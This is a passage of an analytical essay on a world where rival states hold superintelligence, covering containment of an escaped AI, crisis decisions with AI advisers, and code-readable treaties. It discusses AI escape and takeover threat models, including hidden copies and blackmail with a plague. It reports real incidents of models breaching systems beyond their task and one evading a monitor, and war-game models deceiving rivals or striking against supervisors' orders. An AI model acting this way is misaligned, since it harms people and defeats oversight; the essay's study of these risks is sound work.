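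An escaped superintelligence might be impossible to deter. It has no population or capital city to protect, and if it has copies in many places, losing one would do it little harm. It does need chips and electricity, along with people to maintain them until it has its own robots. But its opponents would cut these off whenever they could, however the AI acted, so threatening to do it would not deter the AI. An AI with modest aims might accept a deal, such as some computing power in return for leaving people alone. The commitment problem would make that deal fragile, because the states would keep looking for a way to destroy the AI, and the AI might become strong enough to take more than the deal gave it.

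Threats could work better for the AI than for governments. It could threaten to release a plague unless governments gave it half the world's computing power. Governments could not answer with the same threat, because they need living people and the AI may not.

### How the least careful state sets the risk

Suppose five states have superintelligence, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing control of it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. Now suppose that four of them reduce their chance to 0.1 percent each, while the fifth's rises to 10 percent. The chance that at least one loses control is then 1 − 0.999⁴ × 0.9, or about 10.4 percent, which is roughly twice as high as before even though four of the five states are much safer.

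| Starting from four states at 0.1% and one at 10% | Chance that at least one fails in a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10.4% |
| The four careful states eliminate their own risk | 10.0% |
| The careless state halves its risk | 5.4% |

The careful states therefore gain far more by helping the careless one than by perfecting their own systems. They could share safety techniques or lend it experts, although either might also help it build a more powerful AI. Theft makes the problem worse, because a state that steals a rival's model can keep up in the race but may lack the years of experience that the rival relied on to control it.

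The failures may not be independent. If all five states copied the same design, one hidden flaw could free all five superintelligences together. Suppose each state has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one superintelligence escapes in a given year is 4.9 percent, and the chance that two or more do is about 0.1 percent. If all five always fail together, the chance of any escape falls to 1 percent, but an escape would leave nobody with a controlled superintelligence to fight back with. Different designs are therefore safer if the remaining states can contain one escaped superintelligence, but more dangerous if a single escape is fatal.

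### Why the other states might contain it

The other states would start with most of the world's chips, factories and weapons, and with superintelligences of their own. They might win if a group of people with an AI they control can do whatever an uncontrolled AI with similar resources could do to gain power, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption.

Suppose the escaped AI has 1 percent of the world's resources and people have 99 percent. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI, and each group could copy its strategy, such as building automated factories. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much power as the AI, which leaves people with about 99 percent. People could probably do better than that, because a large majority can stop a small minority, for example by shutting down the data centers it uses.

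Christiano considers the assumption a good approximation rather than strictly true, and a balance of power would make it less accurate in several ways. First, it requires the 99 groups to be on the same side. Suppose each of five states has 20 percent of the world's computing power, and the escaped AI seizes all of its own state's share. The other four states together have four times as much. But if each holds back three quarters of its capacity to guard against the other three, they commit only 20 percent of the world's computing power against the AI, the same share it has.

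The states' AIs also have to be about as good as the escaped one. A new, poorly tested system is more likely to escape than one that has run safely for years, so the escaped AI could well be the most advanced in the world. If its better software makes each chip three times as productive, its 20 percent of the computing power can do as much as 60 percent could with the other states' software, and those states have 80 percent combined. But the least careful state might be one that is behind and cutting corners to catch up, in which case the other states would have better AI as well as more resources.

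A controlled superintelligence could also be at a disadvantage against an escaped one because it waits for orders. The people who control it may need days to approve a plan they barely understand, while the escaped AI can act at once. Their superintelligence could help them judge the plan without explaining every step, but they would have to trust its account, which might be hard just after a rival's superintelligence had escaped.

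Finally, people want things other than power. If they devote only a tenth of their 99 percent to the contest and the AI devotes all of its 1 percent, the AI accounts for about 9 percent of the total effort. That is not enough to win, and governments would surely spend more in an emergency. The AI's greater focus matters more if it has escaped unnoticed, because nobody would know there was an emergency.

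### Why containment might fail

In a passage that Max Ra quotes in a forum comment, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes lists advantages that out-of-control AIs would have over good ones. They could steal, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. They would also avoid the difficulty of getting many different people to act together. Byrnes has asked what it would take to defend the world against such AIs. He worries especially about attacks that come before governments have strengthened their networks and societies, when an AI might be able to destroy its opponents by setting off a nuclear war.

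These advantages weaken the strategy-stealing argument, because a government can copy a plan to build factories but gains nothing by copying a plan to kill everyone. They also mean that the AI might need only one successful attack, rather than having to win a long contest for resources. Suppose it can try six kinds of attack, such as several pathogens, a blackout and a faked missile warning, and the defenders have an independent 95 percent chance of stopping each. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. More time would help the defenders only if they knew which attacks to prepare for.

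Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is a more general version of this worry. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls are useful, some are dangerous, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anybody could have made them at home. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation very likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no global authority can solve problems that states fail to solve together, and at least a few people want to cause destruction.

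Under a balance of power, no authority stands above the rival states. Superintelligent research would discover new technologies much faster, including dangerous ones, and an escaped AI might use one that every government had wisely chosen not to use.

Nobody knows whether a "black ball" exists, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Confident predictions either way deserve little weight, since even William Leahy, an American admiral and explosives expert, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. But an escaped AI might not need a black ball. If it already ran a country's power stations, farms and robots, it could stop supplying people with what they need. This would do the most damage in the AI's home state, and other states might be able to help from outside.

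Even an AI that lost the main fight might survive it. Suppose it has placed 1,000 copies of itself on computers around the world, and the defenders have a 99 percent chance of finding each one. About ten copies would remain. A single surviving copy is enough to preserve the threat, just as a single surviving submarine was enough to preserve deterrence in the earlier examples. Still, a surviving copy can't do much without chips and factories. If the states guarded all large data centers well, they might keep the remaining copies weak without ever finding them, but they would have to keep up the guard for as long as any copy might exist.

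Containment looks most likely to succeed if the AI escapes with few resources and others notice within days. It looks much less likely to succeed if the AI takes over a whole country's computing power or has had months to prepare in secret. If the other states could contain nine escapes in ten, the 10.4 percent annual risk of an escape in the earlier example would mean about a 1 percent annual risk of an uncontained escape.

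### Telling an accident from an attack

Suppose a superintelligence escapes in state A and attacks the power grid of state B. B finds malware that came from A's servers and uses methods that B's spies know A developed. The evidence would look the same if A's government had ordered the attack. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), the columnist Cory Alpert describes the prospect of AI systems causing hostile actions with no political decision behind them. An escaped AI might even want B to blame A's government, since a war would distract both states.

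A could truthfully tell B that it has lost control, but B might not believe it. Suppose B initially thinks that an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Suppose also that a government that attacked on purpose would claim an accident 80 percent of the time, because it loses nothing by lying, while a government that had really lost control would admit it only half the time. A's admission would then lower B's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 percent to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or about 38 percent.

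To convince B, A has to do something a deliberate attacker would avoid. It could let B's experts into its data centers, or tell B where the AI is running and invite B to destroy the site. If an attacker would do this only 5 percent of the time, and a government that had lost control would do it half the time, the chance that A is telling the truth rises to about 91 percent.

A government that had lost control might still have good reason to hide it. Suppose state A has an 80 percent chance of regaining control alone and a 95 percent chance with its rivals' help, but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they would use the opportunity to disarm it. If A counts either being disarmed or failing to regain control as a loss of 100, its expected loss is 20 if it stays silent and 24 (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5) if it asks for help. A therefore keeps quiet, and the AI is four times as likely to stay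 out of control as it would be if the rivals helped.

In this example, A would ask for help if it put the chance of betrayal below about 16 percent. It could feel that safe if its submarines and missiles did not depend on the superintelligence it had lost control of. Secure retaliatory forces would therefore make it less dangerous to admit an accident, as well as discouraging deliberate attacks.

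### How long recent breaches went unnoticed

No AI has escaped human control in this sense, but several have entered outside systems without permission. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its Claude models did so during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly.

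One of these incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 test records but missed the relevant ones. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It also checked whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the three earlier incidents. One of these systems would have missed the worst incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

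The victims may notice even less. An OpenAI agent got into the non-public part of an Australian government health statistics website without being asked to. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to July 18, while other accounts put it in June. Australia's security agencies did not detect it. The government learned of it at least seven weeks later, from an email OpenAI sent to a department's general address on September 10. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing almost two weeks after the email.

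These cases are good evidence that skilled developers make simple mistakes and can take months to discover the consequences. Between allies, the delay led to an official complaint. If a Chinese agent had spent seven weeks inside an American military network, Washington might have been much slower to accept that nobody had sent it there.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would escape or whether anyone could contain it. In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between AIs, and no goal beyond the assigned task. It had also deliberately run the models without the cybersecurity safeguards it puts on its released products. A superintelligence that wanted to avoid detection would be far harder to catch than these models, but states could also use superintelligence to search their records much faster and more thoroughly.

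### Agreeing on a response in advance

The United States and China have taken a first step toward warning each other. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the accompanying talks should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

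EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what either should do after an alert. It also describes Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared answers to such questions, one country could mistake a technical event in the other for an attack.

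States would first have to settle when a state must warn others about its superintelligence. That could be as soon as the AI copied itself onto computers it had no permission to use, or entered a foreign network. The warning would probably have to come within hours, because if an escaped AI doubled the number of computers it controlled each day, a week's delay would leave other states with 128 times as many to find.

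States would also need a way to verify warnings, because a superintelligence could imitate a president's voice and take over an ordinary hotline. Printed codes would help, as would officers stationed in each other's capitals to check in person.

A state's warning that it has lost control of its superintelligence is of little use if other states have already retaliated. States could promise to wait for a fixed period, perhaps 48 hours, before retaliating if the state that gave the warning also opened its data centers to inspection. A state could safely keep this promise only if its own forces would survive whatever happened during the wait. Otherwise, a rival could use a false warning to delay that state's response while continuing an attack.

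Punishment is harder to settle. If states forgave every accident, a government could disguise an attack as one, but if they punished every accident severely, governments would hide their accidents. States might do better to require compensation for the damage and reserve the harshest penalties for concealment. This would have given state A in the earlier example another reason to disclose its loss of control, though it would not help if A expected to regain control before anyone found out.

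The states could also plan a joint response. Each could identify the data centers that others might disable if it lost control, and promise a fixed share of its computing power to the defense. If they could verify these contributions, they would have less reason to hold back most of their capacity to guard against one another. They could practice together on simulated escapes, although each state would reveal some of its weaknesses by taking part.

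Rivals may dislike giving each other this much access, but agreeing to it would be much harder during an escape, when neither government could be sure that the other's messages came from a human.

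## Decisions in a crisis when AI advises or acts

Two states that could each retaliate after any attack have little reason to start a nuclear war on purpose. They could still start one by accident if they respond to a false warning, or if machines act on a warning before anyone has time to check it.

On September 26, 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new. He reported that the alarm was false without being sure, then waited for the ground radars, which detected nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

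A few extra minutes to decide can greatly reduce the risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose a state has one serious false alarm a year, and its staff can explain 90 percent of such alarms within ten minutes and 99 percent within thirty. If its leaders retaliate whenever an alarm is still unexplained at the deadline, the chance of a mistaken launch within twenty years is about 88 percent with ten minutes to decide and 18 percent with thirty. Real leaders would probably hesitate more than this, as Petrov did. A state whose submarines are sure to survive an attack doesn't need a deadline.

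### Why states might let machines decide

A superintelligence might be able to disable a country's networks in seconds, so a state that fears such an attack has good reason to let its own AI respond without waiting for permission. Delegation may also make threats more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because humans have less control over them. But if nobody can stop the automated response, it is just as dangerous when a false warning triggers it.

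*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments would still let machines run the cyberattacks, jamming and drone battles that might lead up to such a decision. Human approval could also become a formality, because an official with two minutes to judge a plan from a superintelligence that has usually been right would find it hard to reject.

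CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", which automated systems could escalate before people had time to intervene. Suppose two rival AIs take turns setting their own forces' alert level 20 percent above the other side's. After twenty responses, the alert level is about 38 times its starting level. The two governments have almost three weeks to talk if each response takes a day, but only twenty seconds if each takes a second.

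If each AI instead set its alert level at 80 percent of the other's, the crisis would fade, however fast they reacted. So the danger comes from speed and overreaction together. Each government could test its own AI against simulated rivals, but it would have to guess how the real rival's AI would respond, because that would be a military secret.

### The first experiments with language models

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they escalate conflicts. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model played eight nations for fourteen turns, each representing a day. On each turn, a nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran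 each model ten times in each of three scenarios, for 150 simulations in all: a neutral scenario, one following an invasion, and one following a cyberattack.

All five models escalated at first, even in the neutral situation, and none significantly de-escalated later. They also tended to build up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. Four of the models rarely or never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never ordered a nuclear strike, and such strikes made up 0.1 to 0.2 percent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, once justified a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear strikes made up about 7 percent of its actions.

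These models are now very old, but a concern from the study recurs in later work. The models often escalated in sudden jumps that Rivera and colleagues could not predict, so a model that had behaved well for ten days might still escalate on the eleventh.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared AI models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts behaved similarly on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The results depended on the model and its instructions.

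### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what they intended to do, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities.

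| Model | Announcements that matched its actions | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 86% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 64% | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 79% | 25% | 38% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. This figure appears to include every higher step too, such as threats against cities, so actual nuclear strikes may have been somewhat less common. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly.

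The models also deceived each other. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, which made it seem trustworthy. Once it was choosing among more serious nuclear moves, its actions went further than its announcements 60 to 70 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with deadlines. Its most aggressive move in a typical game went from sending tactical nuclear weapons toward the front to threatening to destroy cities. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. But the change was large, and it suggests that testing a model only in calm conditions could be badly misleading.

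Accidents made the crises worse. Each time a player made a nuclear move, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and only that player knew the change was unintended. At 10 percent, ten nuclear moves carry about a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. Three players launched all-out nuclear attacks, though two of them had chosen less extreme moves. In one case, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and an accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's cities.

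The rules of the game also rewarded escalation. The side that made the more aggressive move gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Threats to destroy cities had their full effect only after a player had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, whereas a state that attacks an enemy with a secure second strike should expect the opposite. The high rate of nuclear use is therefore weak evidence of how often AI-led states would fight if both knew they could not win.

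### How much depends on the question

Later tests with different designs produced much less nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models single multiple-choice questions instead of long games. They created 9,514 questions from 151 expert-written scenarios by changing the country and the wording, and each model answered every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time but nuclear threats 8 to 22 percent of the time.

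Part of the difference from Payne's results is that small risks add up. His games averaged about sixteen turns, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 percent of games would include at least one. That is half of his figure, and his rules probably account for much of the rest.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent it chose a nuclear option on some tries but not on others. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies. Telling the models that the state's survival was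 at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible significantly raised the rate for only three of the eight models, by up to 8 percentage points.

According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

The most interesting result for obedient AI comes from a much smaller experiment, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players could make any move they liked instead of choosing from a list, and at first they set their own goals. They avoided war, and did so again after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons.

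League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the goal, the freedom to choose any move, or something about the models best explains the contrast with Payne's games. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more weight on the models' training data. Books about nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length but include little about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and a model trained on their statements may treat the exaggerations as accurate.

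Better training might correct a bias like that, but an obedient superintelligence would still be willing to escalate if a president ordered it to win a dispute whatever the consequences.

### Officials in RAND's games

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations, in which participants respond to an imaginary AI crisis. In the simulations that RAND describes in detail, participants play senior American officials advising the president.

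Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on four runs of a scenario that begins with a cyberattack of unknown origin, in which hacked vehicles, robots and other machines kill 26 people in Los Angeles. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Players who suspected China of the attack wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's help in locking down networks. The government could hardly do both. Players also favored more aggressive responses when they didn't know whether another attack was coming.

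They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. A government could take these steps quickly while it waited for better evidence, as long as its rival didn't mistake them for preparations to attack.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), another report in the series, describes six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion program to build AGI within a year and an American company then claims to have built it already. Players who thought that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. That belief made them feel short of time even though no missile was in the air. Rival nations with superintelligence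 could feel the same pressure whenever one of them seemed close to a breakthrough.

RAND's players were all on the American side, and none had a superintelligent adviser. In the games that language models played, the AIs made the decisions, with no human leader to overrule them. Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice, but no leader had to decide whether to take it. None of these studies tested how crises would be handled in a balance of power between obedient superintelligences, where human leaders would choose the goals and superhuman systems would advise them.

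A superintelligence would also reason far better than the models in these experiments. If it reliably follows orders, as assumed here, it would avoid some of their failures. For example, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. The results are more useful as a list of things to check before a crisis, such as whether a system's advice changes with a deadline, a translation or a careless choice of goal.

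### Whether better advice would make crises safer

A superintelligent adviser could examine every sensor reading at once, recognize that sunlight had triggered a satellite's missile warning, and explain its reasoning to an exhausted president. In the earlier false-alarm example, leaders with ten minutes to decide had an 88 percent chance of launching by mistake within twenty years. If their AI could explain 99.9 percent of false alarms within those ten minutes, the chance would fall to about 2 percent. Neither side would need to trust the other to get this benefit.

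An AI adviser could also warn its government that a defensive move would look like preparation for an attack, which might prevent a spiral of mutual fear. A little evidence suggests that AI can recognize such spirals. In one of Payne's games, Claude reasoned that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it recognized an extremely dangerous spiral but escalated sharply anyway, because it thought backing down would encourage every other rival.

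Understanding the danger is therefore not enough if the goal is wrong, and forecasts can also fail. The models usually predicted one another fairly well, but GPT-5.2 badly surprised both of its rivals when it faced a deadline. Gemini identified the risk that GPT-5.2's empty threats were hiding a real attack, but still predicted restraint and lost. A superintelligence would make fewer such mistakes about people, but predicting another superintelligence might be its hardest task.

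Some people also hope that AI advice would be less emotional. This could help an angry or humiliated leader, but Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which heavily computerized war games were more likely to lead to nuclear use, possibly because the computers gave too little weight to human suffering. An obedient AI can take that suffering seriously without feeling fear, but its government has to make clear how much it matters.

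Advice would do less to improve communication between the two sides. A superintelligence could help its government write clearly in the rival's language, but it could also help it deceive the rival convincingly. The rival's superintelligence might detect the deception, or it might wrongly reject a sincere offer of peace. Because each superintelligence works for one government, neither can prove its own side's sincerity just by vouching for it.

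Good advice would probably make accidental war much less likely if governments used it to gain time rather than to act faster. A state with secure submarines could unilaterally refuse to launch on a warning alone and have its AI spend the extra hours finding out what had happened. A state that expected to lose its weapons in the first few minutes would feel much more pressure to let its AI act, even if the AI's advice were just as good.

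## Promises and treaties that superintelligences could enforce

A government can sincerely promise not to attack and still break its word once it grows stronger, so its rivals may attack first. They can't read a president's mind, and even a sincere president can't bind the next one. But they could, in principle, read the code that produces an AI's decisions. This might let states with superintelligences make promises that no government can make today, though they would have to give up some secrecy or control.

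### Programs that can read each other

In one version of the race described earlier, two countries each got 60 if both were careful and 50 if both accelerated. A country that accelerated alone got 74 and left its rival with 26. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if the countries choose only once and can't see each other's choice, both accelerate.

Suppose each country lets a program choose for it, and each program can read the other's code first. Both countries submit the same program, which chooses to be careful if the other program is identical to it and accelerates otherwise. The programs match, so each country gets 60. If one country submits a different program, its rival's program accelerates, and the country that switched gets at most 50. Neither country can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the countries play only once. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz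 named this a "program equilibrium" in 2004, although *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea back to 1984.

An exact match is a fragile basis for peace, because a single different character would make both programs accelerate, and American and Chinese superintelligences would differ far more than that. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible program. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if and only if it finds one, so no rival can take advantage of it.

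Two such programs will cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. Anyone reading the code can prove that if a short enough proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs will find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that if a system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. So a proof of mutual cooperation exists, and both programs find it.

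Programs could also predict each other by simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may run another, until one cooperates unconditionally and all the others copy it. With a 5 percent chance of unconditional cooperation, this takes about twenty levels on average. A country that always accelerated against this program would get 74 five percent of the time and 50 otherwise, or 51.2 on average, which is less than the 60 it would get by cooperating.

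A third country makes this much harder. If each program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the tenth level alone would contain about 600 simulations. Programs that rely on proofs avoid this particular problem.

None of these programs guarantees cooperation. If one country's program always accelerates, the other country can do no better than accelerate too, so mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium. Readable programs turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

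### What states would have to reveal

Full transparency between rival militaries is hard to imagine, but partial transparency may be enough. Suppose a country secretly replaces its program with one that accelerates, and its rival notices with probability *d*. Cheating is then worth 74(1 − *d*) + 50*d*, which is less than 60 if *d* is above about 58 percent. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation an equilibrium could sustain.

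How much transparency an agreement needs depends heavily on how much a nation could gain by cheating. If accelerating alone were worth 1,000 instead of 74, because it led to permanent dominance, the rival would have to notice the cheating about 99 percent of the time. Partial transparency could therefore support agreements on trade or safety testing long before it could support an agreement not to seek a decisive weapon.

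States may also fight because one of them has a secret, as in the earlier bargaining example, where A couldn't prove that it had found a flaw in B's defenses without letting B repair it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can reveal private information on the condition that the other side has committed to a certain response. Here, A's AI would reveal the flaw only after confirming that B's AI would then accept a division such as 800 to 200. B could repair the flaw afterward as long as its AI kept to the division. Both would do better than in a war, which was worth 750 to A and 150 to B.

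DiGiovanni and Clifton give conditions under which such agents can reach an efficient outcome without a mediator. An outcome is efficient here if neither side could have done better without making the other worse off, even with hindsight about all the secrets. This is a promising answer to the problem of private information, but it assumes that A can already confirm what B's AI will do. To make that possible, B would have to show four things:

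- how its AI makes decisions, including any secret orders
- that this AI, and not another one, controls B's forces
- that B has no hidden system that could act outside the agreement
- that B's leaders can't overrule the AI or retrain it to break the agreement

A superintelligence that reliably follows orders will break any promise its government tells it to break, so a rival that reads its code learns only that it obeys its government. To make a believable promise, a government would have to give up control over at least the behavior the promise covers. This might be acceptable for a narrow promise, such as never attacking a rival's early-warning satellites, but it would be much more dangerous for a broad promise that might turn out to be a mistake.

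### Faked and hidden systems

Even a state that agreed to all four could cheat. It could show inspectors one AI and use another, or train an AI to behave peacefully until it received a secret signal. Honest states would worry about inspections too, because a rival that could read an AI's code might copy it or find ways to trick it. Two states could perhaps build a small AI together to inspect both systems, report only whether they complied, and then be erased. But each would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the inspector.

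Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a special processor to each AI chip that lets others verify claims about what the chip has done and will do. To help rivals trust the processor, the two sides could design it together and justify every choice, which would make it harder for either to hide a weakness. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each chip could carry one processor from each side and shut down whenever the two processors disagreed. Using two might raise the added cost from 5 percent to 10 percent.

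Inspectors would also thoroughly examine a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips into the supply, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. With 5,000, the chance would be over 99 percent. Sampling would therefore protect quite well against a large secret project but poorly against theft, because a single compromised chip might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system, and inspectors would have only a 0.1 percent chance of catching it.

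Random sampling can't detect a secret factory or a stockpile of older chips, so Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors track chip production and rely on national intelligence agencies to look for cheating. They expect small amounts of computing power to escape the system but think it could probably still govern the most powerful models. That assumption is less safe once superintelligence exists, because a state with a copy of one might do a lot of damage with little hardware. A superintelligence might also find a way around physical protections that their human designers thought were secure.

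### Racing to make the first commitment

If AIs can make binding commitments that others can see, each may try to commit first. In the game of Chicken described earlier, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if they fight. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and its rival gets 2. Suppose A's AI irreversibly commits to attack unless B gives way. Once B knows this, it can get 2 by giving way or 1 by fighting, so it gives way, and A gets 4 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had held back.

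B has the same opportunity. If both commit before learning of the other's commitment, they fight and get 1 each. Let *p* be the chance that the rival has already committed. Committing is worth 4 − 3*p* and waiting is worth 3 − *p*, so a state should commit if *p* is below one half. In the symmetric equilibrium, each state commits half the time, and they fight in a quarter of cases.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, calls this a commitment race. He worries that it rewards haste, because an AI that stops to consider whether a commitment is wise may find that its rival has already made one. An AI might even avoid finding out what its rival has done, since a threat can't influence someone who doesn't know about it. Superintelligences might finish such a race before any human knew it had started.

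One defense is never to give way to a rival that committed itself in order to extort concessions. Such a commitment would then lead to a fight worth 1, so nobody would have a reason to make it. But the two sides might honestly disagree about what counts as extortion. A might think its larger population entitles it to 60 percent of a disputed resource, while B considers an equal split fair.

B could refuse A's demand just often enough that A would do better to ask for an equal split. Suppose the resource is worth 100 and fighting over it would leave A with nothing. If B refuses a demand for 60 a little over one sixth of the time, A expects less than the 50 it would get from an equal split. If a fight would leave A 1,000 worse off, B has to refuse only about 1 percent of the time. Even then, every dispute in which the two sides have different ideas of fairness and neither gives way carries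 a 1 percent chance of a terrible war.

Commitment races are more dangerous for independent AIs than for obedient ones. A government that can always overrule its AI can't credibly claim that the AI has irreversibly committed the country to war. That power also makes the AI's peaceful promises hard to trust, so governments might allow binding promises of restraint and forbid binding threats. But the two aren't always distinct, because a promise to defend an ally is also a threat to the ally's enemies.

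### A treaty AI built by both sides

Two states could build a new AI together instead of reading each other's existing ones. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese superintelligences design a successor called Consensus-1. Its main purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries, and this purpose overrides any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Both countries replace their old AIs with Consensus-1 at the same time, so that neither gains an advantage during the change.

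An enforcer of this kind would address the commitment problem. In the earlier example, B attacked because A would soon be strong enough to break its promise of an equal split. If both countries' weapons ran on an AI that refused to break the split, A's later strength wouldn't matter, and B would choose the 500 it expected from peace over the 450 it expected from war.

In the story, however, the two AIs that negotiate the treaty are no longer loyal to their governments, and Consensus-1 serves the AIs instead of the people. In another ending, the American AI draws China into a false deal, and China's own AI later helps overthrow the Chinese government. A variation in which both AIs are loyal ends much better, with neither country ruling the other. A jointly built enforcer is therefore only as trustworthy as the systems that design it, and governments may not understand the design well enough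 to check it themselves. They could ask several independently built AIs to review it, which would help unless those AIs shared a flaw or colluded.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman conclude that an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer, provided it had enough power to prevent outside interference. Human institutions change partly because their founders die and later members misremember or reject what the founders wanted. An AI could keep an exact copy of its original goals, and future versions could consult the original AI about unforeseen cases.

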